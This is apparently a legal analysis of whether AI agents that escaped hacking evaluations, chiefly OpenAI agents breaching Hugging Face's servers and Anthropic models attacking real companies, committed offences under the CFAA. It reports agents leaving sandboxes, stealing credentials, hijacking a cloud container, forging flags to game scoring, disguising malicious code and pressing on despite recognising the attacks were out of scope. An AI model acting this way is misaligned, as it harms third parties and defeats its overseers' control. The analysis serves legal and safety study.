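The law professor Eric Goldman calls this an "undefined and currently invisible line" in comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Courts have had the same trouble with older technology. In *Cablevision*, which concerned a service that recorded television programmes remotely, the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But in *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), the supplier of ticket-buying software lost on several grounds. As Goldman understands the facts, ticket brokers operated the software, but RMG kept helping them, for example by relaying their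 requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks.

### Whose errand the agent is running

Wu agrees with the result in *Perplexity* but thinks the panel relied on the wrong fact, that Comet runs on the user's computer. Many other agents run on their supplier's machines, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. If access depends on which machine makes the connection, the same request for a toaster would count as access by the user with one product and by the company with another. Practising lawyers already advise that which machine connects may be a critical factor, according to Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026). Wu objects that whether something is a federal crime should not depend on an engineering detail that users cannot see.

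Wu would have courts presume that an agent carrying out its user's task is an extension of the user, with whatever access rights the user has. The website can defeat the presumption by showing that a particular entry served the agent supplier's own purposes. A shopper who asks an agent to buy a toaster accepts that the supplier must process the page to buy it, but not that the supplier may use her login for its own commercial project. A supplier that does so is itself accessing the site and needs its own permission.

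*AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) applies an idea from agency law, the rules on people who act for others, to shared passwords. Someone who uses another person's login has that person's authorisation only while acting as their agent. Kerr compares this to an employee who is given the key to the boss's house to feed the pets. The employee could use the key at any time but has permission to enter only to feed the pets.

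Wu also relies on *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), in which a support company downloaded Oracle's materials for Oracle's own licensees, using automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's hacking statute, because the company was generally allowed to take the materials, though not by that method. Wu argues that Perplexity likewise did not become an intruder by disguising its agent, because it was still shopping for users.

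Wu acknowledges that a website's operator never sees the user's instruction, so it cannot easily tell when the agent has gone beyond the errand. Wu replies that the operator can examine the requests the site receives and get the rest of the evidence from the supplier during the lawsuit. That should be easier than usual for an agent in a hacking test, because the developer holds both the instructions and the records of what the agent did. Deciding what the errand was is a more serious difficulty, because "order paper towels" doesn't specify which shops are acceptable, and "retrieve the flag" can be just as vague about methods.

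### When nobody asked for the outside system

When a developer runs its own hacking test, there is no separate customer who could be the one accessing the computer. OpenAI both supplied and used the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarizes the lesson of the ruling as being that a person does the accessing, and the hard part is working out which person. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI is the only plausible candidate, unless no person accessed anything.

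The question is easier for the tests at Irregular in which an invented target's address belonged to a real company. Those agents were doing their assigned task when they attacked the address, so it would be odd to say that nobody was behind the access. The testers' mistake about who owned the address is relevant to intent.

Which company accessed the victim's computers is less obvious, because Anthropic supplied the model and Irregular supplied the environment. If the connections came from machines that Irregular ran, a literal reading of *Perplexity* would mean that Irregular accessed the computers and Anthropic only sent instructions. That seems wrong, since Anthropic's model was attacking the target as part of Anthropic's own evaluation. Wu's approach gives a more sensible answer. In AISI's exercise, both approaches point to AISI, which set the task and provided the internet connection.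 Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied the models, much as Perplexity supplied the Assistant.

In the Hugging Face incident, a prosecutor would start from the panel's premise that if an agent is a tool, its actions are those of whoever uses it. OpenAI was using these agents. It had chosen the models, reduced their tendency to refuse and started the runs. Perplexity only sent instructions to software on other people's computers, so if close enough control can ever make a company the intruder, the case against OpenAI is much stronger. It should not matter that the agents worked from a hijacked application on Modal, because hacking through a stranger's computer doesn't make the stranger the hacker.

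The prosecutor could add that the agents were still doing OpenAI's task, since they were apparently still trying to pass the test it had set. Techdirt goes too far in describing the agents in both companies' incidents as doing literally what they were asked to do, by any means necessary, because the test did not ask them to break into another company. But the agents could break in and still be trying to pass the test, just as a student who steals the exam paper is still trying to pass the exam. On Wu's approach, the agents would then have carried OpenAI's own access rights, and OpenAI, as an ordinary customer of Hugging Face, had no right to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

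The Morris worm case also helps the prosecution, since Morris was convicted of accessing computers he had not individually chosen. The comparison is imperfect because he wrote the worm to get into other people's machines, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents out of them.

OpenAI's lawyers could reply that access is an act, and that all anyone at the company did was start a test in what they believed was a closed environment. The CFAA's wording supports them, because § 1030(a)(2) uses only the word "accesses", while § 1030(a)(5)(A) covers *causing* a transmission and California's statute covers causing a computer to be accessed. A judge could conclude that Congress did not mean § 1030(a)(2) to punish people who merely cause access.

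Amazon's paper-towel argument, that a shopper who never chose Amazon has not accessed it, would also help the developer's lawyers. By the same reasoning, a developer that never chose Hugging Face has not accessed Hugging Face. Amazon said that whoever makes the decisions does the accessing, but here a model made the decisions, and the Ninth Circuit has said that a model is not a person. The lawyers could also cite *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English case that Wu cites, under which an employer is liable for what a servant does on the employer's errand but not for what the servant does on a "frolic" of their own. They could argue that the break-in was a frolic and that any doubt should be resolved in the defendant's favour.

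Under this defence, the victim would have no intruder to sue and the state would have none to prosecute, because software, unlike a servant on a frolic, is not a person. A developer would also be safer the less control it had over its agents. Wu's test doesn't support the defence either, since on Wu's account only the company behind the code can hold or exceed delegated authority. Lenity is also a weaker argument here, because the panel was worried about criminalising ordinary shopping, whereas Congress passed the statute to prevent acts like taking over 41 of somebody else's servers.

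The better view is probably that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers through its agents, and that the dispute is over whether it did so intentionally. Most of the argument that nobody accessed them consists of reasons to think that no one at OpenAI wanted the break-in or knew about it. The statute already addresses those reasons with the word "intentionally", which would add little if access itself required a person to choose a target. EFF's commentary on *Perplexity* makes the related point that the panel didn't need to settle hard questions about an AI's intent once it had decided who was operating the tool.

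In many cases OpenAI would escape conviction whether the agents' access was treated as OpenAI's or as no one's. The difference would matter if an employee learned of the intrusion while it was still going on and deliberately let it continue. That decision might supply the missing intention, but OpenAI would also need to have accessed the computer, and it would not have done so if the access was no one's.

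## What counts as authorisation

If OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers through its agents, the access was a crime only if OpenAI had no authorisation. It plainly had none for those servers. But the agents also accessed OpenAI's own computers, a third party's cloud application and some public websites, and authorisation must be assessed separately for each.

The CFAA does not define authorisation, and courts generally give the word its ordinary meaning of permission. A person acts "without authorization" if they have no permission to enter the computer at all. A person "exceeds authorized access" if they have permission to enter the computer but obtain or alter information in it that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Courts disagreed for years about whether the second phrase covered people who misused access they legitimately had.

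### Van Buren and the gate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to run a licence-plate search in a police database for about $5,000. He logged in with his own valid credentials, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them. Someone who may open Folder Y but not Folder X breaks the CFAA by taking information from Folder X, but not by taking information from Folder Y for a bad reason. Van Buren was allowed to look up licence plates, so his motive was irrelevant. The majority pointed out that on the government's reading, an employee would commit a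 crime by reading the news on a work computer.

The Court called its test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter the computer, or a given area within it. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate must be a technical restriction, such as a password check, or can also be a contract or written policy. The Department of Justice generally charges people with exceeding authorised access only where code or configuration divides the computer into areas, and not where the only limit is a contract or an employer's rules.

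A technical barrier can make access unauthorised even if it fails to keep anyone out. Otherwise, no successful hacker would be guilty. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) cites Kerr's distinction between code that is a "real barrier" and code that is only a "speed bump", and Kerr's view that tricking a database into revealing restricted data with malicious input is illegal. The agents did something similar when they used a dataset to extract credentials from Hugging Face's servers through an interface meant for previewing datasets.

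### Public pages and withdrawn permission

Anyone can view many web pages without logging in. The company hiQ Labs automatically collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to quit. LinkedIn demanded in a 2017 letter that hiQ stop, and hiQ sued. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that prevented LinkedIn from blocking hiQ.

The judges distinguished computers that are open to everyone from computers that require permission. A visitor to an open page needs no authorisation, so a letter banning one visitor does not turn later visits into hacking. The court wrote that such a page "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place", as quoted by the National Law Review. The judges also relied on a congressional report that had compared hacking to "breaking and entering". However, the ruling came at a preliminary stage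 and established only that hiQ had raised a serious question about whether the CFAA applied.

A computer's owner can also withdraw permission. In the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), known as the *Power Ventures* case, Facebook users had clicked a button marked "Yes, I do!" to let Power promote itself through their accounts. That arguably gave Power permission to use Facebook's computers, according to Fenwick's *Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease and Desist Letter*. On 1 December 2008 Facebook told Power in writing to stop. It also blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched addresses and carried on. The court held Power liable only for what it did after receiving the letter. It added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

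The two decisions are compatible because Facebook kept its users' data behind a login, while LinkedIn showed the profiles to everyone. A site owner can withdraw permission where permission was needed to begin with. The *Perplexity* panel did not decide whether a user's consent can still count after the site has objected.

Hugging Face did not have to send OpenAI a letter withdrawing permission to enter its servers, because OpenAI never had permission. It also could not have sent one in time, because it did not know who was running the agents. A victim that cannot identify an agent's operator has to rely on technical barriers, which Hugging Face had.

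### Four systems in one escape

The table is based on the technical report by OpenAI. It covers the main systems that the agents entered or took over.

| System | Who could give permission | Whether they did |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox | OpenAI | Yes for the agent's own virtual workspace and its assigned target; no for the machine underneath |
| OpenAI's internal computers | OpenAI | Only for fetching software packages |
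| Outside cloud accounts | The account holder, within the host's rules | No |
| Hugging Face's production servers | Hugging Face, and its users for their own accounts | No |

Hacking inside the sandbox is the purpose of the test, and OpenAI had permitted it. Breaking the test's rules does not in itself make an agent's access unauthorised. In ExploitGym's published results, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had captured the other 90 through flaws it was not supposed to use, as the software developer Voss notes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026). A human contestant who did that might be disqualified, but would not have committed a crime. In *Van Buren*, the government argued unsuccessfully that obtaining permitted information in a forbidden manner was enough for an offence.

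An agent that leaves its sandbox does not necessarily hack an outsider's computer either. The first outside page that OpenAI's agents visited on 8 July was a public bug tracker for an open-source project. Later they passed data through a public service that takes screenshots of web pages. On the reasoning in *hiQ*, nobody needs authorisation to read a public page. OpenAI's own rules about internet access do not change that, because authorisation depends on what the owner of the outside computer allows. The 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise were therefore not necessarily all unauthorised access. One agent there invented online identities, but federal prosecutors do not charge people merely for using a false name in breach of a website's terms.

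The cloud application that the agents took over on Modal is a harder case because it accepted requests without a login. A defence lawyer could cite *hiQ* to argue that there was no gate. That argument would justify sending the application an ordinary request, but the agents exploited it to get full control of the customer's container, the isolated space in which the application ran. The customer had opened the application to the public but had not offered control of the container. Modal's own platform was not breached, so it is the customer who has a complaint.

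The agents also used an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, after finding its login credential exposed on the internet. From 9 to 13 July they used the account to store attack files and other credentials. Permission to use an account has to come from the account holder, and leaking a password by accident does not give permission. The defence is much stronger if the owner published the login on purpose. In 2024 federal prosecutors indicted a freelance journalist, Tim Burke, over unaired Fox News footage, alleging that he had used credentials without authorisation. Voss reports that Burke's lawyers say the service had posted the credentials publicly in a demo.

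Hugging Face is partly open, since anyone can read its public datasets and registered users can upload their own. The agents used other people's credentials to get into private accounts. That almost exactly matches the Department of Justice's example of exceeding authorised access, in which a user with one account on a web service gets into somebody else's. The servers behind the website are different, because ordinary users have no permission to enter them at all.

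Whether the accused is an insider or an outsider affects the charge, because the offences of reckless damage and of causing damage and loss apply only to outsiders. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so its lawyers could argue that it was an insider that exceeded its authorisation. That argument might work for the private accounts, but it is weak for the servers, because it would make everybody who had ever opened a free account an insider.

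### When the computers belong to the developer

OpenAI's agents also hacked OpenAI. They gained administrator rights over the package service by exploiting a flaw that turned an ordinary credential into an administrator's. When they took over the research cluster in July, they also obtained access tokens for the company's store of secrets and created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) calls this a breach, as would any security team. Whether it was unauthorised access in law is much less clear, because OpenAI both owned the computers and ran the agents.

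A human engineer in the agents' place who had a login for fetching packages and forged an administrator's credential would have exceeded their authorised access, because they got around a technical barrier that OpenAI had set up. But if the engineer had used the ordinary login to leave notes for colleagues, however strictly the company had forbidden it, there would have been no offence under *Van Buren*, because they would have used permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The agents did the equivalent of leaving notes in May. According to OpenAI, they built their first message board with shared credentials that the company had given them, and did not need to exploit any flaw.

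An agent is not an employee, however. If it is a tool, OpenAI was using it, and a company doesn't need anyone's permission to enter its own computers. If OpenAI did not access them, no other person did. Either way, OpenAI did not commit a hacking offence against itself. This seems right, since OpenAI was free to decide how much risk to take with its own machines.

An individual employee could still be guilty, for example an engineer who was allowed to use only the evaluation environment but deliberately sent agents to take over the research cluster. The agents would then be the engineer's tool, and OpenAI would be the victim. There is no sign that anyone did this.

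OpenAI also cannot authorise its agents to access other parties' systems. A company that rents a cluster from a cloud provider can let its agents operate freely on that cluster, but not on the provider's own systems or those of other customers. Exploiting flaws in a company's software, however, does not necessarily involve accessing that company's computers. JFrog made the package service, but the agents exploited flaws in a copy running on OpenAI's machines, so they were not accessing JFrog's computers.

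### Whether a test can authorise an attack

ExploitGym's tasks require an agent to attack a target. An instruction to do so counts as permission only if the person giving it is entitled to permit attacks on that target. OpenAI could let its agents attack its own machines, but not Hugging Face's.

The same is true of the tests at Irregular in which the invented target shared an address with a real company. The testers' mistake may be relevant to their intent, but it does not amount to the owner's consent.

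Alston & Bird considers a similar case, in which a company authorises an agent to look for weaknesses in a defined environment and the agent gets into a third party's systems. The firm thinks the CFAA may still prohibit this kind of access, but that criminal intent would be much harder to prove. It advises companies to keep records of what testing they have authorised. These records are useful evidence of what the company intended, but they can't give it the right to enter someone else's servers.

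In July, the agents did not treat the task as covering Hugging Face. One agent reasoned, in text published by OpenAI, that the instructions were to exploit the target, "not external HF". METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. This evidence helps OpenAI show that it never asked for the intrusion, and also makes it very difficult to argue that the test permitted the intrusion.

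OpenAI might also argue that it could perhaps have got some of the private test files by asking for them, because some of its staff co-wrote the ExploitGym paper. The Supreme Court addressed this kind of defence in *Van Buren*. It explained that "so" in "not entitled so to obtain" refers to obtaining information by using a computer one may access. Under that reading, someone who could have collected a paper copy of a personnel file still has no right to hack into the electronic one.

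### Forgiveness after the event

Hugging Face has been forgiving. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said publicly that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the title of OpenAI's July announcement describes the two companies as partners in dealing with the incident. Voss calls the outcome "niceness rather than law".

Forgiving the access afterwards does not make it authorised. The Department of Justice asks whether the defendant had permission "at the time of the defendant's conduct", and at that time Hugging Face was trying to get the agents out. Delangue's remark about malice doesn't settle the matter either, because the offence of obtaining information requires intentional access but no wish to do harm.

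In practice, forgiveness may still matter a good deal. Federal prosecutors are supposed to consider how a prosecution would affect the victim, and a jury may be reluctant to convict if the main witness describes the incident as an accident. But Hugging Face can forgive only on its own behalf, and the Modal customer and the holders of the other accounts might not do the same.

### The policy on good-faith research

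In May 2022 the Department of Justice for the first time told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to improve the safety of the class of machines or services the computer belongs to, or of the people who use them.

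A hacking evaluation that stays in its sandbox doesn't need this protection, because the owner of the computers has agreed to it. If the agents get out, their conduct doesn't fit the policy well. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure its models, not to find flaws in Hugging Face. According to METR, the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. The policy requires security testing to be the sole purpose, and neither OpenAI nor the agents had the purpose of testing Hugging Face's security.

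The requirement to avoid harm is more open to argument. OpenAI can cite its sandbox as a precaution, but a prosecutor can reply that OpenAI had removed safeguards. OpenAI used the results of its evaluations mainly to decide what safeguards its own models needed. It did report the flaws in the package service to JFrog, as a good-faith researcher would. But the agents had attacked OpenAI's own copy of that software, so OpenAI needs a defence least for this part of the episode.

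A more basic problem is that the policy requires the defendant to have intended good-faith research, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to do research on Hugging Face. A developer whose test goes wrong is better off relying on the policy's separate knowledge requirement, which protects people who made an honest mistake whether or not they were doing research.

The policy also lets prosecutors consider whether a case involves a new area of criminal activity or a novel technique, which could count against a developer because novelty may increase the need for deterrence. But prosecutors must consult the Department's computer-crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they plan to proceed against the specialists' advice. These requirements would make it hard for a prosecutor acting alone to test a new legal theory on an AI company.

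### Whether evaluators should have a safe harbour

Congress could go further and write a safe harbour into the statute, protecting evaluators from liability if they met certain conditions. The main argument for doing so is that the Department's present policy is a weak guarantee. Defendants can't enforce it, the Department can change it, and it has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, as a commentary on JD Supra points out. Researchers have some reason to be nervous. Federal prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz with thirteen counts, carrying up to 35 years in prison, for bulk-downloading academic papers that Voss says Swartz was entitled to read.

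The public also has an interest in the testing itself, because a developer that is afraid to test its models' hacking ability may release a dangerous one without knowing it. The people who most need protection, though, are probably outsiders who test a model without the developer's permission, since a developer can authorise its own staff and contractors but may not want to authorise its critics. Kilovaty argues that getting around a model's content restrictions with specially written prompts can be a form of unauthorised access. On that view, a researcher who defeats a chatbot's safeguards to report the weakness might be committing a crime, although Kilovaty accepts that some manipulation of this sort may be legitimate security research.

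The main argument against a safe harbour is that it would come at the expense of third parties such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. If the protection extended to civil claims, these companies would bear the cost of other people's escaped agents, and developers would have less reason to spend money on containment. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, instead wants the law to make developers pay however careful they have been, Voss reports.

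Protecting testers only from criminal charges would harm victims less, but it would also do less good. Testers who are unlucky, or even careless, are already unlikely to be convicted. The protection would most benefit someone who knew that agents were breaking into an outside company and let them continue, and it's hard to see why Congress should protect that person. Hackers might also start calling their intrusions evaluations. The Department of Justice anticipated this in 2022 when it warned that claiming to be doing research is "not a free pass".

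These objections are strong where agents escape into other people's systems, but much weaker where a researcher is only trying to break a model's own safeguards. A sensible statute could protect the researcher and leave escapes to the ordinary law. Congress could still reduce the penalties for escapes if the developer stops the test promptly, tells the victims and pays for the clean-up. That would give developers a reason to search their old test records for intrusions, as Anthropic did, without treating the victims as having authorised the access.

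## Whether the AI agent itself can be the offender

The agents issued every command in these intrusions, but to charge an agent, a prosecutor would have to show both that it is a person to whom the CFAA applies and that it is capable of the intent the offences require. People often confuse these two requirements, but either can be met without the other. A corporation is a person in law although it has no mind of its own. A dog that takes food from a plate means to take it, but it is not a legal person and no modern court would try it.

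### Whether an agent is a person

The CFAA punishes "whoever" commits its offences. Under 1 U.S.C. § 1, "person" and "whoever" in Acts of Congress include corporations, partnerships and similar bodies "as well as individuals", unless the context indicates otherwise. The CFAA defines "person" more broadly in § 1030(e)(12), to include individuals, firms, corporations, educational and financial institutions, governmental entities, and any "legal or other entity".

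A prosecutor could argue that an agent falls under the phrase "other entity" at the end of the statute's definition of "person". But courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more things of the same sort, and everything else on this list is either a human being or an organisation through which human beings act. The wider reading would also have the odd result that an agent could sue in its own name if a hacker deleted its files, because section 1030(g) allows any "person" who suffers damage or loss to sue.

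The word "individual" doesn't help the prosecutor either. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be an inventor because the Patent Act requires inventors to be individuals, meaning human beings. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) treats the case as part of a long refusal to give legal status to anything outside the recognised categories, and notes that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying personhood to AI. Those statutes do not bind a federal court reading the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit's view that Perplexity's shopping assistant was a tool and not a person carries much more weight.

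Congress could change this, because lawmakers grant legal personhood for practical reasons. It would then have to decide what counts as the defendant. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and all or nearly all of them were runs of the same two models. The defendant could be each run, the model, or the whole group that used the message board. Most of the runs were over within days, and the model is a file that OpenAI can copy. Until Congress settles such questions, a court should dismiss any CFAA charge against an agent without considering the agent's state of mind.

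### Whether an agent can intend anything

An agent's intent, if it can have any, may still matter to a case against somebody else. According to Above the Law's summary, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent*, a white paper from Stanford Law School's Center for Legal Informatics, that the law must understand intent functionally rather than metaphysically. On a functional account, a system intends a result if it chooses its steps because they lead to it and tries something else when a step fails, whether or not the system has experiences.

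In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) builds an account of this kind from existing criminal law, most of it English. An agent directly intends whatever it aims at, including the steps it takes as a means. It obliquely intends a side effect that it knows is virtually certain if it succeeds, such as the passengers' deaths when somebody blows up an aircraft for the insurance money. (American lawyers would usually call the second state of mind knowledge.) An agent can intend a result without wanting it for its own sake. In a 1960 case, a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption was still guilty because he had intended to corrupt a public official. An agent can also intend a result that is unlikely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is improbable, and hits, has intended to kill.

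A judge in a well-known murder case told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside. Ashton points out that investigators can look inside an algorithm, although some systems choose actions without explicitly predicting the results, so there may be no prediction to find.

Others think a functional account leaves out something criminal responsibility requires. A guided missile corrects its course towards a target, but nobody blames it. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), the philosopher Antony Duff treats a trial as calling people to answer for what they did. On his view, the defendant must be able to see the law as a reason not to act, offer a justification or an excuse, and understand punishment as condemnation. This fits the rule that a court cannot try someone who is too ill to follow the proceedings, even if they acted purposefully.

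Language models fit this picture less badly than missiles do. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent proposed on the message board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first one dropped it. Judging by its name, the agent that objected was the same one that had found the stolen login credentials and built the malicious dataset. Even so, its objection changed what the other agent did. It is much less clear that an agent could understand a criminal sentence as condemnation. A developer can retrain a model to stop hacking, but that is closer to repair than to punishment.

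The two views partly address different questions. A functional account can establish whether an intrusion was deliberate, which a court may need to know no matter who is on trial. But it doesn't show that the agent deserves a conviction. For that, the agent would have to meet something like Duff's conditions.

### The case for punishing AI

Some legal scholars have nevertheless considered making AI a defendant. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) summarises the best-known scheme, by the criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy. Hallevy describes three possibilities. The AI may be an innocent agent, like a dog that its owner sets on somebody, so that the human behind it is the offender. A programmer or user may be liable because the crime was a natural and probable consequence of programming or using the AI as they did. Or the AI itself may be liable, which Hallevy calls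 direct liability.

Under direct liability, the AI satisfies the conduct element by doing the prohibited thing, or by failing to act when it had a duty to. The mental element is harder to establish, so Hallevy's easiest examples are strict-liability offences, which require no particular state of mind. If a self-driving car breaks the speed limit, the program driving it might be guilty of speeding. The CFAA's hacking offences all require intention or knowledge, so an AI's conduct alone would not make it guilty of them.

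Kingston also reports Hallevy's questions about defences and punishment, including whether a malfunctioning program could plead something like insanity, or an infected one something like intoxication. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face were prosecuted, a defence lawyer could therefore argue that the developer had trained them in the behaviour they were charged with.

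The strongest argument for direct liability is that without it some harms have no offender. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch call it a "hard AI crime" when a system learns to do something that would be criminal if a person did it, though no human told it to. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like one. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they argue that convicting the AI would be coherent, since the law already convicts corporations, and convicts people of strict-liability offences without proof of fault. A conviction might express condemnation on the victim's behalf, and it might deter developers who stood to lose a valuable system. But Abbott and Sarch oppose convicting AI because they think it could have significant drawbacks and would require radical legal changes. They prefer modest reforms to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

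They are right to stop there, and the comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks. The law normally attributes to a company the guilty mind of people who work for it, but in a hard AI crime no human has a guilty mind to attribute to the agent. Punishing an agent also deters only through its owner. An agent has no money, so its owner would pay any fine, and the state might as well proceed against the owner, who can at least put up a defence. If the sentence were destruction or confinement, the developer could hand over a model it no longer needed. OpenAI has already deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the hacking, and says its own researchers cannot use it.

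### What the Hugging Face agents were trying to do

Any functional account needs evidence, and METR's investigators had far more than a prosecutor usually gets about a human suspect. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits.

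To study motive, they had the model examine 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour for recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. Agents could have more than one motive. The model classified 97 as wanting access to the test's scoring program or information about it, 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts, and 66 as wanting infrastructure or credentials. Only 21 expressed a wish to help the other agents. Learning about the scoring program was the main motive for around 60 of the 100.

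An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents given those targets looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the flags. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned, which is why they wanted to know about the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the forged flags, without involving Hugging Face.

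That mistake would not excuse a human. A burglar who breaks into an office for papers that turn out to be worthless is still a burglar. Wanting only to pass a test would not excuse the agents either, because on Ashton's definitions they intended the break-in as a means to that end. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something useful. As with the assassin's long shot, the attack was still intentional even though the plan was poor.

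The agents rarely held back, even when they knew the attack was out of bounds. One acknowledged that it was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found that at most six agents considered alerting a human and none did so. If a human hacker had left a similar written record, a jury would have little difficulty finding intent.

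Prosecutors also often try to prove guilty knowledge by showing that the defendant hid what they did. One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", as if it were routine testing. But the agents' reasoning focused far more on getting past automated checks than on fooling people, and METR concluded that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

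It is unclear how much of this evidence would survive cross-examination. The investigators had no time to check the classification of motives carefully, and they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and its first account of the disguised code did not make clear that the submission was malicious. The same model had also powered about 5% of the attackers, which could have biased its analysis. About 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that the agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests.

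### Mistaking a real company for part of the exercise

The case for excusing Anthropic's models is stronger, because they had been told they had no internet access. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

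A human contestant who had received the same instructions might well have a defence. A mistake of fact excuses a defendant who, because of it, lacked the state of mind the offence requires. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man was not guilty of possessing an unregistered machine gun unless he knew that his rifle had the features that made it one. Someone who believes that every machine within reach belongs to the exercise does not intend to enter a stranger's computer without permission. Under the Model Penal Code's approach, an honest belief of this kind is a defence to an offence of intent, even if the belief is unreasonable. However, jurors are less inclined to accept that a belief was honest when the truth was obvious.

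Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package. Early in the run, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real registry would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the registry was simulated. It needed a phone number to sign up for email and had found no free one, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, while the model had clearly said so about 1% during the incident.

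Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It reliably refrained from uploading the package by the route it had planned only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet.

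Criminal intent depends on what the defendant believed, not on what they would have done if they had known better. A human who sincerely took the registry for a fake would lack the required intent, even if they would have attacked the real one. The model's mistake is therefore not ruled out as an excuse just because the model would have done the same thing anyway. The experiments matter because they cast doubt on whether the model sincerely believed the registry was fake at all.

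A prosecutor might then allege wilful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, but failing to check is not a deliberate step to avoid finding out. In one replay, Anthropic's researchers asked the model how likely the target was to be real. It said 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when they asked why it was continuing.

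The unreleased research model did check at length whether it was on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped. For a human, the mistake would excuse the intrusions up to that point, and stopping would be good evidence that the mistake was honest. But when Anthropic replayed the situation, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. No court has had evidence like this about a human, because a person's actions can't be replayed in this way. Courts try people for what they did on the actual occasion, when this model did stop.

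Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but continued, downloading the users' email addresses and deleting an account. It mistakenly believed that it had permission, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website and the name matched. A human who thought that the organisers had arranged this with the company would have a defence, because that is a mistake of fact. Thinking that anyone may attack whatever they can reach during a contest would be a mistake of law, which is generally no excuse.

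When researchers asked Opus 4.7 in replays, it gave an average probability of 47% that there was an arrangement with the company and 25% that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. A person who carried on despite seeing a one-in-four chance that nobody had agreed would be reckless, but recklessness is probably not enough for the CFAA's access offences. The replays also suggest that permission affected what the model did. Further evidence that the site was real had no effect, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched it from about 69% to 23%. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore has a more convincing defence than Mythos 5, even though Opus 4.7 knew its target was real and Mythos 5 kept denying that its own was.

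In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task. The command for giving up did not work, so, unlike a human contestant, it could not leave. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an outsider's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.

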